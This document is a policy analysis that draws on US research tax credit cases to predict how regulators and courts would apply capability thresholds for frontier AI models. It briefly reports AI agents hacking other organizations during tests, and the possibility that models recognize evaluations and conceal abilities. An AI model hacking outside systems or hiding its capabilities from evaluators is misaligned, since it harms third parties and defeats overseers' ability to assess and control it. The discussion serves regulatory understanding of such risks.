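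Phoenix still lost on the steam pipe. A witness had testified that only three men worked on it, but the time records showed that a drafter had too. The judge could not tell who else might have logged work on it under vague labels such as "design". He added that, even without this problem, Phoenix had often given him an issue and a solution without evidence of what its engineers did in between. That seems a little harsh for the pipe, since he had described those steps himself earlier in the opinion.

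### A scientific method from a law dictionary

Investigation can satisfy section 174 without being experimentation. In Union Carbide, Judge Goeke held that experimentation requires the scientific method, which he defined using Black's Law Dictionary as a technique in which "a hypothesis is formulated and then systematically tested". On his reading, a company should form a hypothesis, test it, analyze the results, and then refine or replace the hypothesis and test again. Trying a change to see whether it meets the company's needs is not enough.

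Companies had persuaded the Treasury to drop the four steps in its 1998 proposal, but a court brought back something similar. The dictionary's definition is a rough account of how scientists work, but a judge can use it to look for evidence that people learned from one trial and used what they learned in the next.

In one project, Union Carbide injected sodium borohydride to remove an impurity from a product while its usual equipment was out of service. The judge agreed that the company had been uncertain about the method and the design. The chemical worked, and the company checked that the impurity was below the limit of 100 parts per million. But the project did not qualify for the research credit, because there was no evidence that the company had experimented with the dose or analyzed the data any further, and its main report on the project dated from before the test.

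In the Amoco project, the first treatment failed. Union Carbide's staff thought that leftover coke might have been the cause, so they cleaned the furnace more thoroughly, tried again and collected data for several more months. The second treatment also failed, and the company stopped before completing the four furnace cycles it had planned. The judge ruled that the project still qualified because a company does not have to keep testing an idea that has no chance of success.

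The other successful project tested a new catalyst for making polyethylene, a common plastic. The catalyst had worked in small plants, but static electricity and other problems appeared in a larger reactor. The company compared it with the old catalyst over many production runs and adjusted the process as it went. The company had no formal reports analyzing the results, but the judge accepted informal documents and testimony about staff discussions.

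In Suder v. Commissioner (2014), the Tax Court was more lenient with the company. Eric Suder's firm made telephone systems for businesses, and 11 of the 12 projects in the sample qualified. The firm knew it could build telephone equipment, but it still had to find the right design for each product. The court relied on testimony and documents from the firm's development work, and it did not insist on exact time records for the 80 percent test. But it reduced how much of Suder's own pay the firm could count because it thought the pay was unreasonably high.

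Siemer Milling did much worse in 2019, getting no credit for any of its projects. It had milled samples of new wheat varieties from suppliers and measured their composition and how much flour they produced. The court said this was more like evaluating products on the market than experimenting, and compared it to an example in the regulations in which a company tries out software packages to find one that suits it. Siemer had also failed to say which of its own products or processes it was trying to improve.

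| Case | Work in dispute | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide (2009) | Five trials at chemical plants | Two qualified | Whether information was already available, and whether staff analyzed one trial before trying the next |
| Suder (2014) | Twelve telephone-system projects | Eleven qualified | Convincing testimony and documents about design and testing |
| Siemer Milling (2019) | Changes in wheat milling | None qualified | Little evidence of hypotheses or analysis, and no clear product or process for the wheat trials |
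| Phoenix Design Group (2024) | Three building designs | None qualified | No proof of what information was missing or how engineers looked for it |
| George (2026) | Trials of drugs, feed additives and a new breed of chicken | Some qualified | Whether farm records confirmed the trials, and whether earlier results had settled the question |

The Tax Court issues decisions like these as memorandum opinions, which do not bind its judges in later cases. Even so, Judge Greaves relied on Union Carbide in both Phoenix and George. In Phoenix, he wrote that a company's evaluation must follow the scientific method. In George, about thirteen months later, he accepted "a process resembling the scientific method" for one group of trials. For another group, he said the company had done at least systematic trial and error, which the regulations allow.

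### Chickens without a control group

In George, the IRS objected to the design of the company's trials on grounds a scientist would recognize. In most of the trials, the company gave a treatment to all the flocks on certain farms and compared them with past flocks rather than with untreated flocks raised at the same time. It also gave some flocks several treatments at once. The chickens that received Calsporin, a probiotic meant to improve gut health, also received HatchPak, Tylan and another vaccine. The IRS argued that the company could not tell which treatment had caused a result.

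The judge refused to require a control group. The company recorded the weight, deaths and illnesses of every flock, and he accepted past data from the same farms as a substitute. He also saw no problem with the mixture of treatments, because the company wanted to know whether a product would work on real farms, where it was always rotating drugs and additives.

His answer is convincing about why the company ran the trials but less convincing about what they could show. Results varied between flocks, so the company could not tell whether Calsporin worked. It also did not know whether Sporulin, another probiotic, had failed because it was ineffective or for some other reason. Both trials still qualified, because the company had met the suppliers, chosen a product, tested it, studied the results and moved on to the next one. The credit is for an honest attempt to find out, and the regulations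 do not specify how strong the resulting evidence has to be.

The company ran a better-designed trial of a third probiotic, Floramax, giving it to some of its farms and keeping the others as a control group. The judge agreed that this was experimentation, but the company received no credit for it because nothing except the consultants' later credit study identified the flocks that had received Floramax. The other two probiotics went into the feed, so they appeared in the recipes the company kept for its mill, but Floramax went into the drinking water.

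The company ran a stronger trial in 2014 to decide whether to change the breed of its larger chickens. It raised the current breed and a new one, the Ross 708, in separate houses on the same farm with the same feed, and the University of Arkansas measured the meat on each. The new breed was expected to add about two cents of margin per pound, or over $4 million a year, and the company switched. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Which Came First*, the judge called this "the cleanest example of the scientific method" in the case. The trial was also unusually well documented, with emails, breed codes and a university report, so the method alone may not explain why the company won.

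The description of the product under test greatly affected the amount of money at stake. The court examined about $55 million of Union Carbide's claimed expenses, according to Mondaq's *US Tax Court Provides Further Guidance on Research Credit Claims*, but the company's two successful projects earned it a credit on only $1,045 of wages. Most of the claim was for raw materials that went into goods the company sold. The court treated the trials as research on the production process, so it did not count materials that the company would have used anyway. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed in *Union Carbide Corp. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2012).

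The George company said it was trying to produce a better chicken, and the IRS said it was trying to produce the same chicken more cheaply. The judge accepted the company's description for the HatchPak and probiotic trials, because healthier and more uniform chickens were a better product. He then treated the chickens as pilot models, which are versions of a product made to resolve uncertainty about it. This let the company count the cost of feeding them, which came to $5.1 million for the 2012 HatchPak trial alone.

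### What do expert witnesses add?

Judges since Norwest have continued to rely more on experts' technical findings than on their conclusions about the credit. Experts are most useful for explaining what people in an industry can know in advance. In George, both sides' experts agreed that a supplier's laboratory tests do not show how a product will perform on a working farm. Their agreement was a major reason the judge found uncertainty about drugs and probiotics that anyone could buy.

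The judge gave the same experts much less weight on whether the company had followed the scientific method. Elizabeth Bobeck, a poultry scientist at Iowa State University, concluded for the IRS that the consultants' credit reports did not contain enough information to show that it had. The company's expert, the poultry nutritionist Corey Johnson, agreed about the reports, but he had also looked at the underlying farm data and thought that the company had followed the method. The judge struck out much of Johnson's report because it went beyond replying to Bobeck's. He then set Bobeck's conclusion aside because she had assessed only the consultants' reports, and the court had to decide what the company did.

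An expert's testimony sometimes helps the other side. The IRS disputed that Union Carbide had run a second Amoco test, because no report on it existed. But the IRS's own expert, Roy Halle, had concluded that the project lasted eight or nine months, which was long enough to include a second test. The judge cited this along with the testimony of four company witnesses. On the burner parts, Richard Martin testified for Union Carbide that nobody could predict the effect of the change without trying it in the plant. But another company expert, a chemical engineer named Wadia, said the project was not research. Martin had more than 30 years of experience with such equipment, but the judge gave more weight to the 18 years of use on the other furnaces.

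### Paperwork or work?

Accountants have tended to read George as a case about records. KPMG wrote in a client note, *U.S. Tax Court* (2026), that the findings "turned entirely on the quality of the taxpayer's documentation". Grant Thornton made a slightly weaker claim in *Tax Court memo reinforces importance of high-quality documentation*, that the refusals were primarily due to poor records. Both firms advise clients on tax, and clients can act on advice to keep better records.

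In *When the Chicken Does Come Before the Egg*, Campanaro and Reddington emphasize the judge's view of the work. They call the decision taxpayer-friendly and present it as a guide for companies that innovate in working conditions, such as farms. Both had represented Phoenix, and Reddington also represented the George family, so they had a reason to stress the parts that favored taxpayers.

KPMG's "entirely" goes too far, because judges do consider what people learned and whether they used it. The 2013 HatchPak trial followed the same procedure as the 2012 trial but did not qualify, because the judge thought the question already had an answer. In Union Carbide, the sodium borohydride project lost despite a detailed memorandum and a research report, while the catalyst project won without formal reports.

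Some companies lost because their records showed that the experiment had not happened. The George company claimed that it had tested higher doses of a drug called Salinomycin along with other chemicals, but its feed recipes listed the same dose as in earlier years. The one added chemical that it named appeared in a single recipe, dated after five of the twelve groups of chickens had gone to slaughter. According to Current Federal Tax Developments, the company also said that it had varied the dose of phytase, an enzyme that helps chickens digest phosphorus, but the recipes showed a constant 0.4 pound per ton. For both claims, the judge used the records to find out what the company had done, as a scientist checking the claims would have.

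In other cases the experiment probably did happen, but the company could not connect it to particular costs or years. Floramax is an example, and so is Phoenix's steam pipe, at least in part. Another is a trial of a vaccine against a respiratory disease in chickens. The standard method was to spray the birds, which protected them unevenly. The company's technicians instead turned off the drinking water until the birds were thirsty, then sent the vaccine through the water lines. People in the industry generally thought this could not work for a respiratory virus, but the company found more even immunity and milder side effects. The judge refused the credit because it depends on spending in a particular year, and the witnesses could not say whether the trials took place in 2012 or 2013.

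The judges tried to assess the work, but they could do so only where records documented it. The most helpful records were ones employees had kept for reasons unrelated to the tax credit. The George company's mill needed feed recipes whether or not anyone claimed a credit, so a judge had little reason to suspect them. The company hired its credit consultants in August 2014, after most of the trials were over, and the judge would not rely on their study alone to identify the Floramax flocks. George suggests that a court deciding what an AI developer knew or tested would give more weight to its engineers' ordinary logs than to a report the developer commissioned after a dispute began.

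## How would agencies and courts handle a trigger based on what a model can do?

Tax judges almost always examine work that ended years earlier, so they depend on whatever records survive. A capability trigger usually applies to a model that still exists, so officials could test it themselves, which should make their job easier than a tax judge's. But they still need to know what to compare the model with and how thorough the test has to be, and the current triggers leave both largely open.

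No court appears to have ruled on a statutory capability trigger yet. Among the EU and US laws on frontier models in force in December 2026, only the EU AI Act has one. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission had asked both companies for information but had not opened formal proceedings against either. The Commission's questions concern AI agents that hacked other organizations during tests, not whether a model is capable enough to come under the Act. The predictions below are therefore inferred from tax disputes, although events in 2026 partly test some of them.

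### How lawmakers and companies word the triggers

Some capability triggers compare a model with other models. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, adopted a similar definition of a frontier model.

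The Commission can also designate a model if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. It must then consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced in full in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*). Three concern what went into the model: the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the training data and the training compute. The others are the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, its reach among businesses and its number of registered users. The only number in the Annex is 10,000 registered business users in the EU, at which the Commission must presume a high impact on the market. The Annex does not rank the criteria or set how many a model must meet.

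Other triggers describe a dangerous ability. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had one alongside its compute threshold, covering models that were very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to obtain biological weapons. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that whether developers had to report depended on the compute figure, which was meant as a placeholder.

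AI companies are now the main users of ability triggers, in voluntary frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. The table includes Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, as summarized in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, along with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version). SB 1047 was a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

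| Source | What the model must do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(64) | "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" | Other models, with no date |
| Frontier Model Forum | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | Existing models |
| SB 1047, May 2024 draft | Perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 | Models of 2024 |
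| OpenAI, "High" threshold | Give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, first threshold | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | What they could do without the model |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon" | What that person could do without the model |
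| Anthropic, CB-2 | Functionally replace the rare expert talent needed to develop novel weapons | Leading specialists |

A trigger that compares a model with the most advanced ones requires officials to know the state of a whole field, which was the weakness of the abandoned discovery test. A dangerous-ability trigger and the list in Annex XIII are more like the current test for a process of experimentation, because officials have to apply general words to the facts of each case. In Norwest, two computer scientists ranked the bank's software projects in much the same order but disagreed about where research stopped. On that evidence, AI experts will probably agree on which of two models is more capable but disagree on whether either is capable enough to meet the trigger.

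### Which models are the most advanced?

The EU definition could lead to the kind of inquiry that the Norwest court made into other firms' software, but the incentives would be reversed. Norwest gained if the rest of the industry appeared less advanced. An AI developer that wants to stay outside the Act gains if its rivals appear far more advanced, because it could then argue that its own model does not match or exceed theirs.

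Officials would have better evidence than the Norwest court did. AI developers publish their scores on shared tests, and independent firms rank their models, which nobody did for trust software in the 1980s. But the strongest models may not be public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on how it covers unreleased models. The word "recorded" in the EU definition might limit the comparison to published results, much as the Treasury's January 2001 regulations left out other firms' trade secrets. That would make the comparison practical, but developers could then lower the baseline by not publishing their results.

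A model that matched the leaders in January may be well behind them by December, although it can do as much harm as before. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and it might cite a rival's better model. The Commission could answer that the developer's model is still as dangerous, but the definition it would be applying compares the model with others.

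In practice, the compute presumption prevents most of these arguments. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it avoids the systemic-risk classification only if it can show that, "exceptionally", the model poses no systemic risk. The comparison with tax credit disputes matters most for developers that try to rebut the presumption and for capable models trained with less compute.

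The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 dealt with the moving baseline by fixing it at the models of 2024, so that the law would cover later models that did as well with less compute. Under pressure from critics, legislators replaced this clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. As *Legal Considerations* explains, the first version would have widened the law over time, while the second would have narrowed it as computing got cheaper. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is also fixed. With a fixed baseline, evaluators must reconstruct what people could do with old tools, which gets harder every year. The research credit has a similar problem, since older firms using the regular method still need their research and sales figures from 1984–1988.

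Officials could also settle the baseline by keeping a list. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical is "new" if it is missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory, so nobody has to argue about what chemists generally know. The Commission must already publish a list of the models with systemic risk. If it also named the models that count as the most advanced and regularly updated that list, a developer would at least know what its model had to match.

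### How much does a model add to what people already have?

Thresholds based on how much a model helps novices, like the uncertainty test for the research credit, depend on what information is already available, which may include textbooks, web searches and older AI models. If older models count, each new model may add too little to cross the threshold, even if the total help has grown greatly over several years. OpenAI avoids this problem by measuring against a 2021 baseline.

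If a trigger has no date, the developer will probably argue that the help its model gives was already available. This prediction rests on Union Carbide, where the judge had to examine what each supplier had actually established before deciding whether the company already had its answer. Officials would have to examine websites and rival models in the same way to decide whether they already offered the help.

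Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the added help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to use either AI models or only the internet for a series of tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

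The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, but that was not quite significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Both sides in a legal dispute could use these results. A developer would say that a randomized trial found no significant effect. An agency would reply that only about nine people finished the core tasks, too few to rule out a sizeable effect, and that the best estimate was that the model helped somewhat. A court could not tell from the words "meaningfully help" which side was right.

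A trial like this is much stronger evidence than a vote among experts, but it is slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after they finished the trial, and companies had released stronger models in the meantime. By September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background. The trial tested older models, so the two findings are consistent. An agency that waited for a trial before applying a trigger would usually be ruling on models that developers had already replaced.

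### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2

The closest thing so far to a decided case is a company's judgement of its own product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

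Part of the evidence came from teams of experts who used the model on difficult research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes graders' estimates that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. It also quotes the participants' own assessments. In the virus group, 13 of 16 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth group.

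Other results showed weaknesses. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents regularly, agreed with the decision but not with how Anthropic reached it. He thinks the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and he doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His complaint resembles the objection to "subjective standards" in the Treasury's 1998 proposal. But he wants a clear line so that outsiders can hold the company to it, while taxpayers wanted to be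 sure of their credits.

The threshold had also changed. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains these thresholds, "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the earlier wording was about help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires the model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

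The new threshold looks harder to reach, since a model could greatly speed up a good team without replacing its best member. The experts' statements that they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2 would probably have counted for more under the old wording. The change may still have been sensible if rare expertise is what limits such projects. But the Treasury's two readings of "discovering" in 2001 suggest that, if a statute used a similar phrase, people would argue over each revision as much as over any model.

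A numerical threshold did not end the argument either. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the company described in early 2026 as a doubling of the rate of progress. In April it had to explain that it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not researchers' productivity. It updated the threshold again before the August risk report. After Mythos 5.2 appeared, Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed this threshold. He cited an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI was accelerating AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times and perhaps by as much as three. Anthropic had already admitted in February that ruling out that its earlier threshold for AI research had been crossed took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

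### How hard did the evaluator try?

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester used it badly. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation." In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its past tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. The teams that tested Mythos 5.2 also reported significant problems with the product and its tools, so their results may understate what the model could do without those problems.

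Tax law would be a poor guide to judging tests under a capability trigger. In the George case, the judge accepted poultry trials without control groups because the company had made an honest attempt to find out what worked. That leniency is reasonable when a company has to show that it tried, because a careless experiment hurts the company's own claim. Under a capability trigger, a careless test helps the developer by keeping the measured ability low, so an agency would have to set a minimum level of effort for testing.

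Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this problem by covering models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" a dangerous ability. A developer therefore could not rely on a poor test result if a little extra training would improve it. But officials would have to decide what "easily" meant. In Betz, the Tax Court drew a similar line between a calculation that engineers had not yet done and an answer that they had to investigate. Disputes would probably be about how much money, time and skill an evaluator may use before a modification is no longer easy.

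### Would officials judge the file or the model?

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can obtain access to a model to evaluate it, which no tax judge can do. It has had this power, along with the power to request documents, since August 2026, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Before those powers began, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure to get access to Mythos if it needed to, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

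The AI Office's first formal step was nevertheless to request information from developers, which it did on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the hacking incidents, but the office found them insufficient and asked for more (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A tax audit usually starts with a request for information too, and an agency with few staff has good reason to read documents before it runs its own tests.

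The legal argument over those incidents is about what counts as research. The AI Act exempts research activities, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers testing before release. The Commission may instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks. Companies have an incentive to define "research" broadly, both to claim the tax credit and to qualify for the AI Act's exemption.

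When officials test a model, they will have to decide which version to test. Fable 5.2 refuses some requests that Mythos 5.2 will answer, although the two are the same model underneath. Executive Order 14110 covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching its dangerous abilities. Article 51 has no such provision. A developer could argue that only the capabilities of the product on sale matter, and the Commission could reply that users sometimes get around safeguards.

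Models, unlike the steam pipe in the Phoenix case, may also behave differently when tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* says its assessment is limited because the company's models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and might have hidden abilities. An official test may therefore be no more reliable than the developer's own records. Officials will probably want both, and everyday logs will probably be the most useful records, as in George.

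### Would a named test with a pass mark be better?

A legislature could avoid much of this by naming a test and setting a score. Developers would know whether the rule covered their models, and officials would not need to weigh seven criteria or ask what a novice could find online. Article 51 already lets the European Commission move toward this by adding benchmarks without a new act of parliament.

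The recent history of ARC-AGI-3 shows the difficulty of basing a trigger on what a model can do. The test puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one. ARC Prize verified these results, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard set-up.

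Suppose lawmakers had set the threshold at 75 percent in March, when no model was anywhere near it. On the standard set-up, the law would now cover Fable but not Astra, even though Astra has a perfect score with different software around it. If the law counted the best result on any set-up, it would cover both, but officials would have to look for better set-ups, and companies would argue about how long they should look. Even with an exact threshold, coverage would depend on the evaluator's effort.

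The eight months from March to November are also short compared with the time lawmaking takes. *Legal Considerations* notes that a US agency usually takes between several months and several years to change a regulation. A pass mark that only the best model can reach when officials propose it may cover many ordinary models by the time it takes effect. Once most models reach the top score, the test can no longer be used to distinguish frontier models from the rest.

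Even a test that lasted would have to measure the right thing. Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, calls for benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model learns unfamiliar rules, which is little evidence of whether it could help someone make a weapon. Tests of biological knowledge are more relevant to that risk, but the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues already did well on such tests, and the novices who used them did not finish significantly more of the work.

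Tax judges and officials have mostly refused to use numerical cutoffs to decide technical quality. The Norwest judge, for example, would not set a percentage for a "substantial" improvement. A benchmark score could instead work as training compute already does under Article 51. A high score would create a presumption that the developer could try to rebut, and a low score would not exempt the model. An outdated benchmark would therefore not leave a gap in the law before the agency replaced it. For any model that scored below the threshold, though, the agency would still have to decide what the model could do and how thoroughly to investigate.

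## How has the 80 percent test worked in court?

The research credit's technical test contains one firm number, because Treasury regulations define "substantially all" in the 1986 statute as 80 percent. Companies and the IRS therefore argue about what to count, since they have little reason to dispute how much experimentation is enough. The choice of counting method can move the same project from 40 percent to 90 percent.

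### How to calculate the percentage

The company starts by naming the business component, because the test applies to each component separately. It then lists every activity on that component that counts as research. The cost of each activity must fall under section 174. Section 41 also excludes some activities, such as research after commercial production begins, adapting an existing product to one customer's needs, and copying an existing product. The remaining activities make up the denominator of the fraction.

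The numerator is the part of that list that belonged to a process of experimentation. The company has to measure both halves in the same way, by cost or on some other reasonable basis. In words, the fraction is:

> research activities that are elements of a process of experimentation ÷ all research activities on the component

The fraction measures activities, so the cost of materials counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator. A shipbuilder may claim millions of dollars for steel and still have to pass the test on its employees' wages. The accounting firm EY reasons in *Seventh Circuit affirms Tax Court's holding that a company could not claim* (2023) that a contractor's work can count but a payment for cloud hosting cannot, because that payment buys a service rather than research work.

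In one example in the eCFR text, a carmaker wants to save fuel by lowering a model's hood, but this changes the airflow to the engine and cooling system. Its engineers design, simulate and test several versions, which makes up 85 percent of their work on the update. The other 15 percent involves no comparison of alternatives. The whole update qualifies, including the 15 percent, as long as that part is still research under section 174, but at 79 percent the whole update would have failed.

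Under the shrinking-back rule, a company that fails the test can try again with a smaller component. Suppose a motorcycle engine builder develops a new carburetor and modifies an existing engine to fit it. If the engine as a whole fails, the company applies the four-part test to the next most significant part, which may be the carburetor. The routine work on the rest of the engine then drops out of the denominator. If that part also fails, the company can continue down to the most basic element of the product. The IRS cannot use the rule to remove pieces from a component that has already passed. To calculate the smaller fraction, a company needs to know what it spent on each part.

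Companies can lose before anyone calculates a percentage if they do not define the component clearly. Cajun Industries, a construction company, named two refineries and two flood control systems as its components. The IRS paid the company a refund and later sued to get it back, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Taxpayer Loses Claim for Research Credit* (2023). The Fifth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court in New Orleans, rejected the credits because the company had not clearly defined its components and its clients had funded the research, according to Grant Thornton's *Fifth Circuit upholds denial of construction firm's R&D credit*.

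### Trinity Industries and the newness of ships

Judges first had to apply the 80 percent test to whole ships in *Trinity Industries, Inc. v. United States* (2010). Trinity designed and built vessels for military and commercial customers, and it wanted credits for its tax years ending in March 1994 and March 1995. Judge David Godbey of the Northern District of Texas considered six vessel projects and found that two passed. One was the Mark V, a fast special operations craft that was hard to detect and could fit inside a cargo plane. The other was a barge for dirty oil. In a later phase of the trial, he allowed a third vessel, the Queen of New Orleans, and rejected two tugboats called the Penn Tugs.

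Judge Godbey did not explain how he reached 80 percent for the ships that passed. He described what was new about the Mark V "to give a flavor of the effort required". When the government complained that Trinity's claim included costs such as insurance, he declined to go through the costs line by line, reasoning that Trinity could not have developed the ship without them.

The judge had little else to work with. Trinity had no costs for the separate parts of each ship, partly because Hurricane Katrina had destroyed many of its records, so it claimed the credit only for whole ships. As a result, the court could not apply the shrinking-back rule. A judge who must decide whether a whole ship qualifies, without detailed costs, will probably rely on a general impression of how innovative the ship was.

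In *Trinity Industries, Inc. v. United States of America* (2014), the Fifth Circuit applied the test to the Penn Tugs, a project that was partly experimental. Each tug locked onto a barge through a mechanical arm, so the two could sail as one ship with a smaller crew. The judges accepted that designing the hull had involved some systematic experimentation, since Trinity had used computer modeling and revised the hull at least four times. But other companies had designed the arm, and Trinity could not show that it had experimented in the same way on the rest of the tug, such as the raised pilot house. The project earned no credit because it fell short of 80 percent.

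Trinity also had a reason to argue that some of its older ships were not research. Under the regular credit, counting a ship as research in the base years of the 1980s reduces the credit for later years. After Judge Godbey rejected four of the first six ships, Trinity's former vice president of engineering, Phil Nuss, testified that four of the ten ships in the base were no more experimental than the rejected ones. Removing them would cut base-year research spending from $49.5 million to $26.7 million. The appeals court agreed that the same standard must apply to both periods and told Judge Godbey to decide whether he believed the testimony. He had awarded Trinity about $136,000 for the two years, and it was asking for about $4.5 million.

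### Eleven ships at Little Sandy Coal

Little Sandy Coal Company, which owned Corn Island Shipyard in southern Indiana, made the argument about newness directly. It claimed a credit of $1,141,713 for the year ending in June 2014, covering 11 vessels of kinds the yard had never built before. The IRS rejected the entire claim. The two sides agreed that the result for two representative vessels, a tanker barge and a dry dock, would decide the claim for all 11.

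The yard based the tanker on an earlier one, the Penn 80, but changed a lot of it. It used three-dimensional modeling to redesign the notch in the stern where a tug pushes, and redesigned the towing bridle after finding that the first version interfered with other parts. The dry dock was a floating structure that partly sinks to let a ship in, then lifts it out of the water for repairs. The yard had never fully designed one before. One of its side plates went through five revisions.

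Most of the claimed costs were for building the vessels. For the tanker, the company claimed about $2.5 million in production workers' wages and $3.9 million in supplies. For the dry dock, it claimed $146,109 in wages and $1.9 million in supplies. It also claimed $609,276 for engineers and managers across all 11 vessels, without dividing that sum by vessel. It had estimated what share of each person's time went to research. For the lead engineer, Bud Johnson, the estimate was 60 percent, or $173,996 of his pay. Colleagues testified that such estimates were "reasonable" or "fair".

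In the U.S. Tax Court case *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2021), the company argued that a vessel that was more than 80 percent new must have involved more than 80 percent experimentation. It said the tanker's redesigned hull alone made up 90 percent of the vessel, and that the dry dock was entirely new. Judge James Halpern rejected this argument because the test measures activities, not parts of a ship. An engineer can design a new part without experimenting. A small, complicated part may also need more experiments than a large, simple one, so a new hull could make up most of the ship but account for little of the research. He declined to follow Judge Godbey's opinion if it meant that newness was enough. He also objected to the insurance costs, since even the 20 percent that need not be experimentation must still be research.

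Judge Halpern was right that a ship's newness can be a poor guide to how much experimentation went into it. The company's approach would have given the largest credits to the yards that used the most new steel. Newness is still attractive as a measure because anyone can compare a finished ship with an older one, while it is much harder to establish what the engineers tried and rejected.

The company also offered an estimate based on time. Brian Meunier, an engineering technician, analyzed the production workers' time records and found that they had spent 87 percent of their hours on the tanker on items that differed from the Penn 80. Hours do measure activity, but Meunier had counted time spent building new parts, which is weak evidence of how long anyone spent testing them. He had also left out the engineers and managers, who were most likely to have experimented.

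### Were the welders experimenting?

Little Sandy Coal had a better argument for counting the production workers, which was that its tanker and dry dock were pilot models. Section 174 can cover the cost of building a pilot model, and the judge in George treated some of the chickens as pilot models. A pilot model can be a full-size, working product that the company later sells. In one of the regulation's examples, an aircraft maker spends $5 million on a working vertical-takeoff aircraft, and the full $5 million counts as research costs.

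Judge Halpern did not decide whether they were, because he concluded that the argument would not help the company. Section 41 distinguishes people who engage in research from people who directly support it. The regulation's example of support is a machinist who makes a part for an experimental model. A company can claim the machinist's wages if the research qualifies, but the machinist is not experimenting. On his reading, the production wages for a pilot model counted in the denominator, as research costs, but never in the numerator.

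For the tanker, he generously assumed that all $609,276 of the engineers' and managers' pay was for experimentation on that vessel. The fraction was then $609,276 divided by $3,114,767, or 19.6 percent. The dry dock had far lower production wages, but it could reach 80 percent only if about 96 percent of the engineers' and managers' claimed pay for all 11 vessels was for work on it.

The judge also tried leaving the production wages out of both halves of the fraction, as he might have to if the vessels were not pilot models. That left only the wages of the engineers and managers. Johnson had designed ships, but he had also dealt with customers and managed the yard, and the draftsmen had mostly drawn what engineers gave them. Nobody had recorded how much of their time went to each vessel or to experiments, so the judge could not calculate a percentage.

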